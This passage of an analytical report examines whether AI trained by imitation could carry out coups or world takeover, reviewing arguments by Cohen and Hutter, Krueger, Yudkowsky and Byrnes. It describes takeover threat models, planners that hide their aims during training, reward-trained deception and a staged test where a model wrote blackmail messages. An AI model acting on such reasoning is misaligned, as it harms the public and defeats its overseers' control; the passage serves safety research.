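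A model could likewise draft a thousand ways of approaching a colonel about a coup, but no program can check which of them would work. Trying one on the colonel would show whether it worked, but it would also reveal the plot to him. The model could rehearse with a simulated colonel, but the simulation would be only as good as its predictions of his behavior. In Payne's nuclear games, predictions of an opponent's behavior failed when a deadline changed the opponent's incentives.

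Some schemes are more like proofs, because a planner can check them before using them. For example, an attacker who can build an accurate copy of a computer network can test an attack on the copy until it works, and then attack the real network only once.

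## Is an outcome that no human has achieved out of an imitator's reach?

An attacker may be able to rehearse on a copy of a computer network, but nobody can rehearse taking over the world. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that a very advanced system that learned by imitating people is unlikely to gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone else defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few who got it would accept extinction, so a system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Since training pushes the system to become indistinguishable from people, better training should make this outcome less likely.

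The fact that no human has done something is weak evidence that an imitator can't. Amundsen was the first to complete the Northwest Passage, and he relied partly on skills he had copied. People may also have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, rather than because they didn't want to. If so, the human record doesn't show how people behave when they have that ability, and an imitator that acquired it would be in a situation that the people it imitates never faced.

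The claim that few people would accept extinction is stronger, because it concerns what people want, and extinction would kill their own families and friends. It is still a prediction about people with far more power than anyone has had.

### A guarantee for imitators that ask

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves a more precise version of the idea. It covers settings that never reset, where a single mistake can change everything that follows. The imitator begins with no knowledge of the demonstrator and deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. With the remaining probability, it queries the demonstrator for an action.

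Suppose the imitator cannot tell whether a driver turns left at a junction 50% or 60% of the time. It might turn left 50% of the time, turn right 40%, and ask in the remaining 10%. As it learns more, the estimates converge and it rarely needs to ask. The main theorem puts an upper limit on how likely the imitator is to bring about an event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout.

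The theorem's limit applies to one-off outcomes because the imitator does not have to experience the event first. However, a language model in pretraining cannot query the people who wrote its training text for the next word, and it learns its best estimate of each probability instead of a cautious underestimate. The theorem also limits only events that would be unlikely under the demonstrator, so an imitator of someone who regularly robs banks could do the same.

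### A plot that works only in the story

Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) imagines one way an imitator might cause a catastrophe. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, a model starts to treat its recent actions as part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It predicts that the AI in such a story would take over the world, and because its predictions determine its behaviour, it does the same. Branwen considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

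Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would normally conclude that the text it is predicting comes from a superintelligence. People on Earth produced its training text, so human authorship is the better explanation unless the prompt itself begins a story about a superintelligence. They accept that someone could deliberately lead a model to this conclusion, as with ChaosGPT, an AI agent whose user told it to destroy humanity.

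Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author, who does not know how to take over the world. The author can have the AI seize every government's computers in the story, but if someone connected the character to a real internet terminal while the author was typing, little would happen. An imitator of the author would be no more dangerous than the author.

This answer is good for world domination but not for smaller schemes, because novelists know how to write a threatening letter. In Anthropic's staged tests, a model that may have been continuing a thriller wrote blackmail messages that could have worked on a real executive.

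The answer also depends on the text being fiction. A historian can describe a successful plan without being able to devise it, because the historian only has to report what happened. If a prompt looked like a truthful history of an event that has not yet occurred, a perfect predictor would predict what that history would contain. To continue it convincingly, the predictor might need a plan that would really succeed. But a good predictor would also take into account that histories of the future are nearly always fiction, so this is a less direct way to get a working plan than it sounds.

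### Copying a planner without the planner's limits

The AI researcher David Krueger raised a different worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People plan, so a system that imitates their decisions well should learn something close to their planning process, but probably not exactly the same process. For example, people look only a limited distance ahead and are often satisfied once they have enough of something. An imitator might learn to plan without those limits, and so pursue an ordinary goal to an extreme that no person would.

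Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small errors in copying the process might do little harm, and that developers could choose kinds of models that are less likely to learn planning.

Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this argument in which a predictor learns limitless planning because it is simpler. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is a shorter description than "achieve this goal the way a human would", which has to account for human shortcuts and lapses of attention. They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its training text, and people do not behave like limitless planners. Someone may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but will not first take over the world to prevent interruptions. Chipmakers put enormous effort into making smaller chips, but their behaviour is still easy to distinguish from that of a planner that would do anything to succeed.

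This reply is stronger because pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Suppose a description of the limitless planner is 1,000 bits shorter, but the planner predicts human text slightly worse, with an extra loss of 0.001 bits per token. The extra loss cancels the advantage of the shorter description after a million tokens.

The calculation works only where the two kinds of planner would write different things. Choosing what to cook tonight doesn't require looking far ahead, so we can't tell from someone's choice how far ahead they could look. A model might therefore behave like a human in familiar situations and like a limitless planner elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely, because a rule that switches from human behaviour to perfect planning in a few cases is more complicated than one that describes human behaviour throughout.

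The reply also assumes that the model has trained for long enough. A neural network might first learn that people plan, and only later learn how lazily they do it. A half-trained model could then plan less like a human than the finished one. This matters little during pretraining, because the model's predictions do not yet control anything outside the training computer.

### Predicting more than the writer could do

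These replies assume that imitators of human text will plan roughly as well as humans do. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can require more ability than writing it.

Suppose a web page lists 7,387 followed by its prime factors, 83 and 89. The person who wrote the page could choose the two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict what comes next. With large primes, factoring is much harder than multiplying. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT models to succeed at it, but a model that did would have a lower loss.

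The same is true of more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper reports experimental results that the scientists may not have been able to predict. An essayist may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word. Yudkowsky also compared the model to an actress playing a real person. She has to work out which mistakes that person would make, but playing them correctly does not make her equally prone to mistakes.

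Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPT models train on is harder than being a human. Readers disagreed in the comments on his post about what this meant. One defended the conclusion by pointing out that nearly every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi, leaves room for more than human ability, and Yudkowsky confirmed that reading. He was claiming that training to predict text keeps rewarding improvement after a model has passed human ability, but we can't infer from this how far any actual model will get.

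Knowing a model's abilities is also not enough to predict how it will behave. An actress who plays chess well will still lose a game if she knows her character would lose it. A model could likewise have abilities that none of the writers it imitates had and still produce human-like text, as Cohen and Hutter expect. The danger would come from a part of the model that used those abilities for something other than prediction.

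### Planning inside a predictor

Cohen and Hutter respond to a remark Yudkowsky made three months before that post, though not directly to the post itself. He wrote that a system that can simulate a human doing means-end reasoning (working out how to reach a goal) must contain the ability to do such reasoning. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, this planning component then discovers that it could best reach its goals by controlling humans, and tries to do so.

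They first object that the model needs to plan only the way people do, fairly well but a bit lazily. Nobody has shown that simulating perfect planning would help it predict what people write.

They also point out that a planning component does nothing until something gives it a goal, a list of possible actions and a prediction of what each action would do. Suppose a model is simulating an executive who wants to manufacture computers and can send e-mails and use a bank account. The component might work out which e-mails to send and which payments to make, but its output is only a set of values in memory, and no factory receives an order unless something sends the e-mails. The component could affect the real world directly if its list of actions included writing those values into memory, but a model does not need to include that action to simulate an executive.

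This is persuasive for a model that only predicts text, but once developers connect the model to an e-mail account, its output sends the e-mails. The safety argument then depends on the first objection, that the plan will be no better and no more ruthless than a human's.

Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to an argument that Yudkowsky made in 2008. He argued that a very good predictor might need a component that decides what to think about, with accurate prediction as its goal, and that this component might try to take over the world's computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation it belongs to. The simplest explanation of that experience is that its choices affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world.

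They also consider a planner that hides its aims by imitating people perfectly during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and then pursues its own goal after release. They argue that during training its only useful contribution would be to approve the model's prediction of human behaviour every time. Approving every prediction requires no intelligence, so training would tend to put the planner's parameters to better use. They acknowledge that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

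These arguments are also much weaker for models trained with rewards for outcomes on tasks that involve tools. A component of such a model can learn that its choices change files, send messages and determine later rewards. It would then have evidence that its choices have effects outside its own calculation, and intelligent planning would help it earn reward.

Byrnes rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he credits pretraining with nearly all of a current model's ability and argues that the model produces skilful output mainly because a human would have written something similar in similar circumstances. So he does not think inhuman abilities explain what models can do now, although prediction could in principle reward such abilities. He warns that this could change if reward training grows enough.

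### Byrnes's dilemma

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes uses artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean AI that can go far beyond anything humans know. An AI can't accomplish something very difficult by choosing actions at random, so something must explain how it finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may imitate skilled people, or it may have certain results as its goal and search for actions that bring them about. He calls this search consequentialism. In this report's terms, it combines foresight with selection on outcomes.

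A search for results is ruthless by default because it accepts any action that works, whereas an imitator is not, since most of the people it imitates aren't ruthless. A search designed to treat a person's happiness as good may drug them by force, and one designed to treat lying as bad may learn only to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says researchers who worked on such systems before language models became popular saw this kind of behaviour constantly.

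This leads to a dilemma. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people have written, and someone will eventually build superintelligence another way. If developers take language models far beyond human knowledge, they will have done it by adding a powerful search for results, and the models will lose the safety that came from imitation. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but thinks the danger is much the same in both cases.

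Several readers objected that humans also go beyond what they have been taught. Someone invented writing, for example, without having been taught to write. A good imitator of humans should therefore copy how they invent things as well as what they have already invented. One reader argued that if language models cannot do this, they are imitating people badly, and their failure does not show a limit on imitation.

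Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a simulated world. Humans in that position invented language, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need some way to select which of their new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their mistakes would compound until the whole system went wrong. Byrnes argues that the ideas have to be tested to see whether they work. As the models learned more from those tests, the influence of human text would fade.

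This is close to Campbell's theory that every real gain in knowledge depends on trying things and keeping what works. It also suggests that an imitator might need selection on outcomes even if it had copied human habits of thought perfectly, because the inventors it learned from had to test their ideas against reality too.

But testing ideas does not have to make the tester ruthless. Human inventors care about results, and most also care about other people. Some readers suggested that a model could judge new lessons by the values it already had, much as people do, and that developers could keep training its character as it learned. Byrnes agrees that such a system is probably possible, since humans are an example. But he attributes human kindness to evolved social instincts, and says nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a powerful AI. He also fears that any test strict enough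 to keep the model's ideas accurate would eventually outweigh its original values.

### Can an imitator learn a subject that nobody taught it?

The disagreement depends partly on whether a model can learn something really new without further training. Byrnes compares a man called Joe before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe at either point, but cannot imitate Joe's learning well enough to learn a subject missing from its training text.

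In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposed training a model on text that contains no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it, then giving it several textbooks on the subject and asking difficult questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail. The ideas of linear algebra build on one another, so that understanding eigenvectors, for example, requires knowing how to multiply matrices. Byrnes argues that working through these ideas takes more steps than the model's fixed number of processing layers allows. Writing notes would not help, because the notes would make no more sense to the model than the textbooks did. The model's parameters also stay the same as it reads, unlike a human student's brain, which changes over weeks of study.

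One reader replied that notes do remove the limit on the number of steps. If the last layers reach a conclusion and the model writes it down, the first layers can use it when processing the next token. The reader also suggested that reward training could teach a model to write the kind of explanation it can use most easily. Byrnes answered that an explanation the model writes is just another page of the textbook. The reader conceded that current models were bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient, but said human progress in mathematics has been inefficient too.

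Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment. Lampinen and colleagues' networks, which learned by imitation how to experiment, are some evidence against his prediction, but they had to work out relationships among only a few variables, not a large body of connected ideas. Proofs that go beyond human knowledge don't settle whether he is right either, because a proof checker provides the kind of test that Byrnes says new knowledge requires.

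The answer matters less for most one-off plans than for superintelligence, because most such plans, such as a military coup, don't require new discoveries in fields like mathematics.

### Outcomes that humans do achieve

Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns total control over humanity followed by extinction. It does not rule out harms that humans have often caused, such as coups. About half of the coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, so a system that overthrew a government could still be accurately imitating a human, though an unusual one, and users can prompt a model to imitate such a person.

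Humans have also achieved outcomes between a coup and world domination, so the argument that no human has done it does not apply to these. In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes points out that Stalin had only human intelligence and still gained dictatorial control over some 200 million people. An imitator of Stalin could do a great deal of harm without doing anything unprecedented, though it would lack his allies and his position in the party, which can matter more than skill.

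### A model that is no longer a pure imitator

The safety argument also assumes a system that has only learned to imitate. Cohen and Hutter say it does not cover systems trained by reward to plan far ahead, which they consider a serious danger. They also draw this distinction in a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as agents trained by reward, with a penalty that keeps them close to a predictive model.

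The penalty is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, called the KL divergence. If the predictive model gives action a a probability q(a) and the trained model gives it p(a), the penalty in bits is

Σ p(a) · log₂(p(a) / q(a)),

where the sum runs over every possible action. A model that always takes an action with q = 1/1,000 pays about 10 bits. If q is one in a million, it pays about 20.

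Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty does not reliably control behaviour when the predictive model is a learned estimate of a trusted person. The formula suggests one reason. Suppose the person would never sabotage a colleague's work. If q were the person's true probability of sabotage, it would be zero and the penalty would be infinite. But a predictor trained only on observations of the person cannot rule out sabotage, especially in a situation unlike those observed, so it assigns sabotage a small probability. The penalty is then finite, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

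The weakness is worst in unprecedented situations, where one-off plans take place, because a careful predictor is least certain there about what a person would do. The theorem about cautious imitators avoids the problem by having the imitator ask the demonstrator when it is unsure, but a penalty doesn't provide a demonstrator to ask.

Byrnes describes a related problem in *Foom & Doom 2*. He divides a model's behaviour after pretraining into three kinds: niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn to betrayal given the opportunity, and everything else, such as rudeness or incoherence. Most niceness in human text lasts. When people rate a model's answers, they reject the rude and incoherent ones but cannot tell lasting niceness from the false kind. Both therefore become more common, and lasting niceness still far outweighs the false kind. Rewarding the model for completing tasks can change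 that balance, because it favours whatever works, including deception. This account is simplified and not backed by measurements, but it explains how a model could become less like a typical person without becoming less pleasant to talk to.

### A million copies of one person

Cohen and Hutter ask whether a system behaves like a human, but developers can run many copies of it at once. A large group of copies need not behave like any human, even if each copy does. In reply to a reader, Byrnes imagined an AI that could do everything the mathematician John von Neumann could. A developer with enough computers could run a million copies, each thinking faster than any person and sharing what it knows directly with the others. If each thought ten times as fast as a human, together they would do in one year what would take one person ten million years of thinking at human speed.

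No large group of talented people has taken over the world. Members of such groups disagree, compete for credit and keep secrets from one another, which makes conspiracies hard to organise. Identical copies of an imitator could predict each other far better than the officers in a coup can. But they would still have to persuade soldiers who are not copies, and a million faithful copies of a decent person might refuse to take part.

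More copies would also not provide more attempts at a one-off outcome. They could divide the work, look for mistakes and draft a reply to everything a colonel might say. But they would tend to share blind spots because they would all have learned from the same text. For example, if nobody wrote down that the colonel had changed sides, none of the million copies would know.
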